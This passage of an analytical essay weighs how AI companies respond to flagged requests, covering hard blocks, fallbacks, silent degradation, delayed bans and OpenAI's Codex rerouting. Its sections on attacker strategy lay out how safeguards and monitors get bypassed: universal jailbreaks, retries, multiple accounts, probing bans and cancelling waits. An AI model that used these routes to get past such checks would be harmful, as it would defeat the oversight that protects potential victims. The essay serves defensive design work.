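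Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar choice. By default, it holds text back until a scan finishes. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, this adds some delay but makes the filter more accurate.

### Checking conversations afterward

Offline monitoring, which Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5, means searching stored conversations for misuse after they have taken place.

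When no user is waiting for a reply, a company can use a larger, slower classifier and let it read a whole conversation, or everything an account has sent that month. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the company can also search its records for earlier uses of it, which a live filter can't do. Anthropic keeps 30 days of records for Fable 5, so such a search could go back a month.

Monitoring after the fact can find misuse without preventing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) makes this point about how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. OpenAI valued the monitoring as evidence of how its models behave, but said it didn't protect against harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard because it was asynchronous.

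### Counting flags

According to the same system card, a fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether it is harmful, high-risk dual use or neither. Flagged sessions go through further automated analysis, and people review some of the most serious. Each account accumulates "strikes". Depending on the product and the case, OpenAI may send a warning, remove the account's access to advanced cybersecurity abilities, or suspend or ban the user.

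In a test built from difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags on answers were correct. The share of correct flags could be higher or lower in everyday use, where most cases are easier but far fewer are harmful.

Counting each account's flags should help, because random mistakes rarely flag the same person many times, but some mistakes aren't random. In a hypothetical case, a company has 100,000 users who each send 100 requests a month, and it investigates every account with at least ten flags.

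| Group | Accounts | Share of requests flagged | Average flags per account | Accounts with ten or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 99,490 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Security professionals | 500 | 20% | 20 | about 499 |
| Attackers | 10 | 50% | 50 | 10 |

Ordinary users receive nearly 50,000 mistaken flags in total, but no ordinary user reaches the threshold. That is a big improvement on refusing each flagged request. However, about 98% of the accounts that reach the threshold belong to security professionals, because the classifier keeps making the same mistake about their work.

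OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and gives this as its reason for launching a verification program on the same day as the model. It also says it may penalize high-risk dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. Those are better grounds for a penalty than a count of flags, though they take more judgment to assess.

A company also has to decide how long a flag counts. In the earlier example, an honest user reached 20 flags after about 4,000 requests, which would take 200 days at 20 requests a day. If flags expired after 30 days, the same person would have about three at any time. Expiry also helps attackers who work slowly.

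### Rerouting in Codex

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex shows how penalizing accounts can go wrong. The company released this programming model on February 5, 2026, and treated it as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability on its scale of dangerous abilities, because it wasn't certain the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, while OpenAI held back the full developer access that would let customers automate its use at scale.

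Logged-in users had the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities by default. When OpenAI rerouted suspicious work to the older GPT-5.2, it sometimes switched the whole account. A programmer who tested a login page might therefore get the weaker model for unrelated work the next day. OpenAI told users they could regain access to the newer model by joining its Trusted Access program.

The promised notices came late, and at first only a test version of Codex's command-line tool had them. The lack of notice made the account-level checks especially confusing, since users who didn't know about an earlier flag had no reason to think it was affecting their current work.

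The customer who had found the older model's name in a log wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that the switch happened again after verification. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a forum member accused OpenAI of locking people out with false alarms and then asking for identification to let them back in. It's unclear from these complaints how common the mistakes were, but OpenAI expected rerouting to affect only a very small portion of traffic.

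OpenAI accepted that verification wouldn't suit everyone. It said it planned to move from account-level checks to request-level checks "in most cases".

OpenAI added request-level checks. In March, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* reported that GPT-5.4's safeguards included blocking higher-risk requests. But OpenAI also kept its penalties on accounts. Its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the model's cybersecurity safeguards built on those of GPT-5.3-Codex, and in April OpenAI still listed account-level enforcement among the safeguards for GPT-5.5.

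Complaints also continued. In an independent blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan wrote that repeated flags could send all of a user's requests to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. Vaughan cited a user who was flagged in April while doing routine work on the appearance of their own software.

By June, OpenAI had retired both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. It then introduced temporary account-wide checks for GPT-5.6. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) summarized user reports that flags carried over into unrelated sessions and that logging out didn't clear them. Some flagged users had also been unable to complete the verification that might have helped them.

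In November, OpenAI still said that even approved members might see messages about temporarily limited access and fallback models. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many users each kind of check affects, so it is unclear whether request-level checks now handle most cases.

Some account-level checks are worth keeping because a check on one request would miss a pattern that only appears over several weeks. OpenAI believes that the most serious cyberattacks are long campaigns, and that it can judge the risk better from a whole campaign than from a single action. But a few uncertain flags don't justify giving someone a weaker model for every task.

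### How much gets out before the company acts

Suppose an attacker gets 30 harmful answers a day and the company closes the account after three days. The attacker has 90 answers by then. In general:

answers released = answers per day × days until the company acts

A perfect hard block would have released no harmful answers, but real ones miss some requests. If a hard block stopped 95% of the same requests and nobody acted on the account, 1.5 harmful answers a day would get through, or 90 over 60 days. Over a long enough period, a late ban can therefore let through fewer harmful answers than a good filter with no penalties, provided the attacker can't return.

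However, an attacker can change the daily number. One who expects a ban on the third day could ask for 300 answers a day and get 900 in total. Delayed enforcement therefore needs a limit on how quickly an account can send requests.

False positives also increase the number of answers an attacker gets, because they slow enforcement. OpenAI warns that they add to the material to review and can delay the detection of real attackers. If a backlog pushed the ban in the example from the third day to the fifth, the attacker would get 150 answers instead of 90.

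How much those answers matter depends on how many the attacker needs. If a project requires *N* answers that the attacker can't get elsewhere, and the attacker collects *r* of them a day, the project takes *N*/*r* days. A ban after *T* days arrives in time only if

*T* < *N*/*r*

In other words, the harm must take longer to assemble than enforcement takes to arrive.

| Project | Answers needed | Time needed at 30 a day | Share obtained before a ban on day three |
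|---|---|---|---|
| Months of work | 2,700 | 90 days | about 3% |
| A week of work | 210 | 7 days | about 43% |
| One decisive answer | 1 | less than an hour | 100% |

The months-long project passes the test easily. The week-long one also passes, but the attacker keeps nearly half of the answers and may be able to finish with another company's model. The test treats all answers as equally useful, so it is too easy to pass if the attacker asks the hardest questions first.

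A single decisive answer fails the test no matter how quickly the company reviews its flags. Even an asynchronous filter, which lags by 1,000 characters, could be too slow, so the company has to check such an answer before releasing any of it.

Delayed bans can fail even against the months-long project if the attacker uses new accounts. Thirty accounts that the company can't link would together collect all 2,700 answers in three days, before any ban takes effect. At $30 each, they would cost $900. The company should therefore compare its delay with the fastest an attacker could work using several accounts rather than one.

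More capable models shorten the time too. OpenAI says its models can now work alone for hours or even days on complex tasks. If a better model did ten times as much useful work in a day, the 90-day project would take nine days. A three-day delay would still be short enough, but a two-week delay no longer would be.

Closing an account only stops the user from getting more help from that company. If someone gets a decisive answer on the first day but needs three months to build something with it, a ban on the third day achieves little. But a warning to the police or the intended victim might still prevent the harm. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the shooting without contacting the police.

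### When the monitor misses the attack

Delayed enforcement is meant to catch attackers who get past the live safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that people might find new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex, but said that anyone who used one could still be detected and face enforcement.

This is less reassuring if the same classifier supplies the flags for both. In Codex, the reasoning model that checks whether an answer is safe also triggers the deeper analysis of a user's activity. OpenAI paid testers to attack that model, and in 1,375 hours they found six complete universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that causes the model to classify a harmful answer as safe may leave no flag to count.

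Attacks often leave other traces, though. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards in about ten hours, but it depended on retries. It succeeded on 77.8% of the test tasks with up to 200 attempts at each. An ordinary user making that many attempts might collect many flags before succeeding. A company can also rely less on one classifier by using a different one for offline monitoring.

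### What an attacker gains from a delay

A late ban reveals much less to an attacker than a block does. If the attacker sends 500 requests before losing an account, the ban doesn't show which requests raised flags. Even if a single request caused the ban, finding it by repeatedly testing half of the remaining requests would take about nine rounds. With a three-day delay each round, the search would take 27 days and use up to nine accounts, and the company may have retrained its classifier by then.

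Online game companies sometimes ban cheaters in batches for the same reason, so that sellers of cheating software can't easily tell what gave it away. In the meantime, players put up with more spoiled matches. The same delay could do far more harm if an attacker were getting help with a cyberattack.

The main weakness of using only delayed enforcement is that, unlike with a fallback or a safe completion, an attacker gets full answers from the best model until the company acts.

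Each answer is also cheap, because a $30 account that provides 90 harmful answers before it closes adds only about 33 cents to the price of each. The earlier search for a wording that got past a hard block cost about $3,000 in closed accounts. Delayed enforcement alone makes that search unnecessary, and 300 answers would require four accounts, or $120.

A company can raise that price by limiting new accounts. If an account could get only five such answers a day in its first month, it would yield 15 before the ban, at a cost of $2 each. Honest new users would face the same limit, but many wouldn't reach it if it applied only to sensitive topics. Identity checks can make replacement accounts harder to get, but OpenAI lists banned users returning under new identities as a remaining risk.

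### A wrongful ban compared with a wrongly blocked request

An honest user whose request is wrongly blocked loses one answer and perhaps a few minutes. Someone who sends 50 requests a day loses 350 answers in a mistaken seven-day suspension. By that measure, mistaken suspensions would have to be 1/350 as common as mistaken blocks to do the same total harm.

The comparison is less extreme for a professional whose work keeps triggering the classifier. Blocking ten of their 50 daily requests would cause them to lose 70 answers in a week. A mistaken week-long suspension would still cause them to lose five times as many, and a permanent ban could be much worse. Switching to another company limits the loss, but it doesn't bring back unfinished work or saved conversations.

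A penalty does more damage when it applies to a whole organization. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that a business may temporarily lose access for everyone if it doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier. If 200 people each sent 50 requests a day, a seven-day cutoff would leave 70,000 requests unanswered, possibly because of one person. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

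OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from organizations with zero data retention. It doesn't say why, but a company that doesn't store conversations has less to examine later, so it has more reason to act at once.

Mistakes about accounts can be hard to correct. In November, OpenAI apologized after a technical error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual members of its cybersecurity program. Those members had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user reported being restricted to a small model after OpenAI suspected that someone else was using the account. The user said they had followed all the instructions and contacted support but heard nothing back. That restriction concerned account security, but a mistaken flag for misuse could leave someone equally stuck.

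Delaying a ban makes it harder for attackers to work out what triggered it, but it also makes it harder for an honest user to appeal. A user banned on Friday can't explain a request from Tuesday without knowing that it caused the ban. The company could reveal more to a human reviewer than to the user, but the reviewer would then have to guess at an explanation the user could have given.

A temporary restriction on one topic does less damage than a ban. OpenAI's list of penalties includes removing only an account's access to advanced cybersecurity abilities. If one in ten of a programmer's requests concerned security, a mistaken seven-day restriction would affect 35 answers instead of 350. The rerouting that Vaughan describes would affect all 350, although the programmer would still get answers from a weaker model.

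## Choosing and combining responses

A company can use different responses for different flags. It can refuse requests on one topic, send those on another to a weaker model, and watch accounts for patterns in both. The table compares what each response does to a single flagged request.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | Signal to an attacker | Payoff for an attacker | Cost per attempt | Speed |
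|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | High: no answer | Clear | None | Low | Immediate |
| Partial answer | Low for general questions, high for experts who need the detail | Weak, unless the answer says what it leaves out | Some, and pieces can add up | Low | Immediate |
| Visible fallback | Low if the weaker model is good enough | Clear | Up to the weaker model's level | Low | Immediate |
| Silent degradation | Hidden, and very high if the user relies on a bad answer | Weak, but repeated comparisons can reveal it | Reduced by an uncertain amount | Higher, because each wording takes many tries to judge | Immediate |
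| Friction | Low for one flag, high for someone who gets many | Clear | Full, if the request passes | Slightly higher | Seconds or minutes |
| Human review before the answer | A long wait | Clear but late | None, if the reviewer decides correctly | High in time | Minutes to days |
| Delayed enforcement | Nothing at first, very high after a mistaken ban | Weak and late | Full until the company acts | The price of a new account | Days or weeks |

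Unless the company also counts flags, attackers lose little on each attempt under most of the immediate responses, because they can try again at once.

Explaining a flag helps honest users correct their requests, but it also gives attackers more information than the decision alone would. *FORK* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, assumes an attacker who can see whether each of the agent's actions took effect. If the safeguard gives no explanation, this attacker still learns whether it approved each action, but nothing more.

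A company could mislead attackers instead. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers attackers who use a model to judge which attempts worked, and assumes that this model correctly discards standard refusals. A harmless answer that looked like a success would be harder to discard. But an honest user flagged by mistake would get the same misleading answer, which is the main objection to silent degradation.

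Waiting gives the company more evidence, but a late response can't undo what an agent has already done. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents in business settings, therefore counts a block that follows a harmful action as a failure. This happened in none of its runs. Of the ten blocks by AI companies' safeguards, nine came before the agent had used any tool.

### How the response changes what to flag

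Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that an ordinary answer would then do, *R* the harm that remains after the response, and *C* the cost of the response to an honest user. The company should respond when

*p*(*H* − *R*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

The left side is the harm that the company can expect to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost to honest users. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

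*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H* − *R*)

Suppose *H* is 100 units. A hard block prevents all the harm, but an honest user loses 1 unit, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 1%. A fallback leaves 20 units of harm, but an honest user loses only 0.2, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.25%. With the fallback, it is therefore worth flagging requests that are only a quarter as likely to be harmful.

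In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) applies the same reasoning to online comments that a website can leave up or remove. Yadav assumes that removal leaves no harm, so *R* is zero.

The formula compares one response with an ordinary answer. A company that has several responses available should choose the one with the lowest expected total of harm and cost. With the same invented units, the totals are:

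| Chance that the request is harmful | Ordinary answer | Fallback | Hard block | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.00 | Ordinary answer |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.99 | Fallback |
| 10% | 10.00 | 2.18 | 0.90 | Hard block |

Above about 3.8%, the hard block is better than the fallback because the extra help the weaker model gives attackers outweighs its benefit to honest users.

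Human review can fit between the two. If a review cost 0.5 units and always reached the right decision, it would be the best choice for probabilities between about 1.5% and 50%. The true range would be narrower because reviewers make mistakes and cause delays. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tests a similar rule for content moderation, setting the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected mistake. At that ratio, review is worthwhile only if the automatic decision is more than about 64% likely to be wrong. For a request about weapons, a mistake could be so harmful that a much smaller chance of error would justify a review.

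All these thresholds depend on a good estimate of *p*. Yadav tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 comments that people had rated. When it gave a 97% chance that a comment was toxic, only about 49% of the human raters had called it toxic. If a company's classifier estimated a 1% chance of harm for requests that were harmful 0.1% of the time, the company would send them to a weaker model when it should have answered them normally.

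*R* is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what attackers do next. A hard block prevents all of the harm only if the attacker gives up. If half the blocked attackers eventually got the answer by retrying, *R* would be 50 and the threshold for a block would rise to about 2%. A company that makes retries harder therefore gets more protection from each block.

### Does a milder response reduce the total burden?

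One objection to graduated responses is that they encourage companies to flag more requests. Each mistaken flag does less harm, but honest users may lose as much in total as they did under a narrower hard block.

In the earlier hypothetical of a million requests, the classifier flagged 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose the company replaces its hard block with a fallback, then widens the classifier's boundary until the classifier flags all 100 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones.

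| Policy | Burden on honest users | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block, original boundary | 5,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Fallback, original boundary | 1,000 | 2,400 | 3,400 |
| Fallback, wider boundary | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Changing the response helps, but widening the boundary more than cancels the gain. The wider boundary adds 25,000 mistaken flags, which burden honest users by 5,000 units, and prevents only 400 units of harm. With the fallback, catching those last five requests is worth at most about 2,000 extra mistaken flags.

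A company that applied the formula correctly wouldn't widen the boundary this far, but one that underestimated the loss to honest users might. If it put the loss from each fallback at 0.01 units instead of 0.2, the total loss from the extra flags would appear to be 250 units, and the flags would look worthwhile. Companies have some reason to make this mistake, because most of the loss falls on users, who may not complain about a mediocre answer.

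Claude Fable 5's wide safety margins at launch show that the concern is realistic. Anthropic said it accepted users' frustration in order to make the model's other abilities widely available. That is a good reason if the alternative was a later release, but it doesn't show that the margins were the right size.

A higher total burden can be justified. If the wider boundary had caught 100 more harmful requests instead of five, the extra flags would have prevented 8,000 units of harm, which is more than the burden they added. Even then, most of that burden would fall on specialists who work near the boundary, while everyone would benefit.

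### Anthropic's four cybersecurity categories

In its rules for Fable 5, Anthropic sets a policy for each of four cybersecurity categories based on estimates of risk and legitimate use.

| Category | Examples | Who benefits | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Attackers far more than defenders | Block all of it |
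| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Either, depending on who is asking and with what authorization | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Mostly defenders | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analyzing logs or malware | Defenders | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

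Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited category, such as ways of avoiding detection by security software, but judges that attackers gain more from them.

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. These requests are unlikely to be harmful, so a company that judged each one separately might answer them. Anthropic flags them anyway, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary will probably still get nothing dangerous.

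The formula misses this benefit if *H* includes only the harm from the request itself. Flagging a harmless request for a network scan may not prevent any harm directly, but it makes the dangerous request next to it harder to reach. The company should count that protection too, though it is hard to measure.

A wide margin protects well against minor jailbreaks but may do little against a universal one, so it can't replace account monitoring.

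The categories differ greatly in risk, but a block in any of them is normally a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. With the invented units, a hard block becomes better than a fallback at 3.8%. A request for ransomware would be well above that threshold, while most requests in the safety margin would be far below it.

The difference may be small, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and will probably refuse to write ransomware too. The single response is also simpler to build, and the classifier doesn't have to place each request in the right category. But the result then depends on the safeguards of two models, and the company has to test both.

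### Why Anthropic blocks distillation requests outright

Claude Opus 5 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to another model but gives no answer to requests that its distillation classifier flags. These requests ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning, for example word for word. A competitor could use that reasoning to train another model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that competitors can use distillation to copy powerful abilities with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them. The copied model may also lack the original's safeguards, so the harm can continue after Anthropic closes the copier's account.

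This explains why Anthropic restricts distillation, but not why it stopped using the fallback it had at Fable 5's launch, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes. Anthropic's developer guide now says the category has no recommended fallback, but doesn't give a reason.

The most likely reason is that another model can't tell an honest user how Opus 5 reached an answer. Opus 4.8 didn't do the reasoning and doesn't receive it after a switch, so it could only invent an explanation or produce reasoning of its own. But someone trying to copy a model could still use Opus 4.8's reasoning as training material.

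Honest users also have better options, such as asking Opus 5 for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result, or a lesson on the concept. Developers can request a summary of the model's reasoning. A block therefore does little harm to most honest users, although it would still hinder a researcher who needs the exact text.

The argument about copiers is weaker than it looks, because they can send their requests directly to Opus 4.8. The main reason for a hard block is that the fallback would do little for honest users.

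### When a hard block is still right

A hard block is right when one answer could do grave harm and the company has neither a safe partial answer nor an adequate fallback. For example, someone might have nearly finished a biological weapon and need one missing detail. A partial answer would either contain the detail or be useless. A weaker model might also provide it, and banning the user a week later would be too late.

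Clymer and colleagues describe a method for showing that safeguards make misuse too slow, but they acknowledge that it is hard to apply when a few requests can cause significant harm. Their example assumes that an attacker needs at least two weeks.

The best reply is that this argument can justify blocking almost anything. If the possible harm were 1,000,000 units instead of 100, a hard block that did 1 unit of harm to an honest user would be worthwhile even if the chance of the larger harm were one in a million. A company could use that reasoning to refuse all questions about viruses, and nearly everyone it refused would be honest. Some of them might be developing vaccines, so refusing them could also cause grave harm.

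The reply is right that a frightening topic isn't enough. *H* should include only the harm that the answer adds, given what an attacker can already find and what they would still have to do. For most questions about viruses, this added harm is close to zero. *C* should include the value of the research that a block would delay.

But the reply doesn't rule out hard blocks for a short list of answers that would remove a real obstacle to mass harm. It does mean the company should keep the list narrow, test whether other sources already give the same help, and offer verified access to people who need the answers for their work. Unverified users would still get a block.

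### How combinations fail

Responses that work well separately can undermine each other. A delayed ban hides which requests caused it, but if the company also shows a notice whenever it falls back to a weaker model, the attacker can see which requests were flagged. They can then change their wording, or move to a new account just before the company would ban them.

The company can keep some secrecy by basing bans on other evidence, such as the results of a slower classifier that reads whole conversations afterward. An attacker could then lose an account over requests that never produced a notice, but an honest user could too.

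A wait stops working if users can skip it by canceling a request and trying again. The earlier attacker needed 2,000 flagged attempts, and the 30-second checks added about 17 hours. If the attacker can cancel each request one second into the check and send a new wording, the delays add up to about 33 minutes. Honest users would still wait the full 30 seconds because they want the answer. The company can prevent this by refusing new requests from the account until the wait ends, or by counting canceled requests as flags.

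Mild penalties can also add up for one person. Suppose a toxicologist asks Claude Opus 5.5 50 questions a day in one conversation, and ten of them would trigger a flag. Ten hard blocks would be a total penalty of 10 units. Falling back to a weaker model for only those ten questions, at 0.2 units each, would total 2. But by default, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch. If the first question triggers the switch, all 50 answers come from the weaker model, and the total penalty is again 10 units.

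Under Anthropic's current billing rules, the toxicologist also pays for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer. If a company also delayed the answers and counted the flags toward a suspension, the same mistake by one classifier would make the toxicologist's answers slower, worse and more expensive, and might get the account suspended.

A company that approves each penalty separately could miss their combined effect, because each looks small for an average user. It should add up the penalties for its most affected honest customers. It could also set a limit for each account and respond to flags beyond that limit by inviting the customer to verify, instead of adding another charge or delay.

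Anthropic says it is starting to consider "account trust signals" when it refines these safeguards, but it doesn't say what those signals are. A long record of harmless work would be a good reason to estimate a lower *p* for the toxicologist's next request. But relying on such records would also make established accounts more valuable to steal.

### Tests of whole policies

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whole moderation policies. Most research measures how accurately a classifier flags requests, which doesn't show what happens to users afterward. The paper's main test used 1,250 conversations involving sexual content, hate, violence or self-harm. The researchers compared filters that checked the prompt, the answer or both, and then tried rewriting flagged answers instead of blocking them.

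| Policy | Conversations with a safe, relevant reply | Conversations with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Check the prompt and block | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Check the answer and block | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| Check both and block | 45.8% | 0.96% |
| Check the answer and rewrite | 95.0% | 2.40% |

Checking only the answer did much better for users than checking only the prompt, probably because the models already handled most of the harmful prompts safely. Checking both prevented 18 more harmful replies than checking only the answer, but lost 498 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful reply is at least 28 times as bad as a lost good one, which may be true of instructions for violence but not of a crude joke.

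Rewriting reduced the share of blocked conversations from 9.6% to 0.24%. The same 30 harmful replies reached users under both policies, because the filter didn't flag them. The test was small and nobody was trying to defeat the system, so it doesn't prove that rewriting is always as safe as blocking.

The gain for users may also be smaller than it looks. Hu and colleagues counted a refusal as relevant if it addressed the prompt, but never counted a filter block as relevant. Of the 109 rewrites they read, 72 were refusals tailored to the request and only 37 were substantive answers. Some rewrites about self-harm left out information about crisis services. The 109 weren't a representative sample, but they show that a policy can score well while withholding what people asked for.

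Adding another stage doesn't always improve a policy. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared a simple prompt filter with one that sorted prompts by risk and checked some of the answers. The answer check stopped seven harmful answers and six harmless ones. The benefit far outweighs the harm in the invented units, where a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a mistaken block, but the balance would be much worse in ordinary traffic because nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful.

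Several classifiers may also share the same weakness. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions. The main model refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. Even the best of seven monitors, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, missed 153 of those 344. All seven together missed 184, because each had to be less sensitive to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%.

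Many correct flags prevent little harm because the model would have refused those requests anyway. A company should estimate *H* from what its model would have answered. Training can help with the shared weakness. When Karne trained one classifier on all three versions of harmful requests, along with matching harmless ones, it went from catching 24% of the harmful requests the model would answer to catching 89%.

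Tests of AI agents have started to include companies' responses to flags. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests programming agents under different levels of restriction, leaves Fable 5's fallback on and records when it is triggered. If a company's safeguards refuse a task, the benchmark counts the task as a failure and still includes the cost of the attempt. It also compares how often safeguards are triggered at each restriction level, because an agent that keeps retrying after its own system denies permission might look like an attacker.

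None of these tests measures how long a determined attacker would need to defeat a combination of classifiers, bans and identity checks. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to do this. If an attacker needs answers to *r* requests, could use *Q* answers a day from an unprotected model, and must spend *E*(*r*) days getting past the safeguards, then

total time = *r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*)

Suppose an attacker's project needs 300 answers, collected at ten a day, so it takes 30 days. Getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 70. If 20 of 100 would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only five would persist for 70, the safeguards stop 15 attackers.

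The method can cover graduated responses as well as blocks. Account bans add to *E*(*r*). Testers grade each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to being as helpful as the unprotected model's, so an answer from a weaker model could earn partial credit. But the method leaves out the burden on honest users, so a company would have to measure that separately before choosing between two policies.

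The company would also have to keep testing after release. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless, and the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a company that responded within a month would have been in time. But the parameters were only examples, and Clymer and colleagues warn that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.
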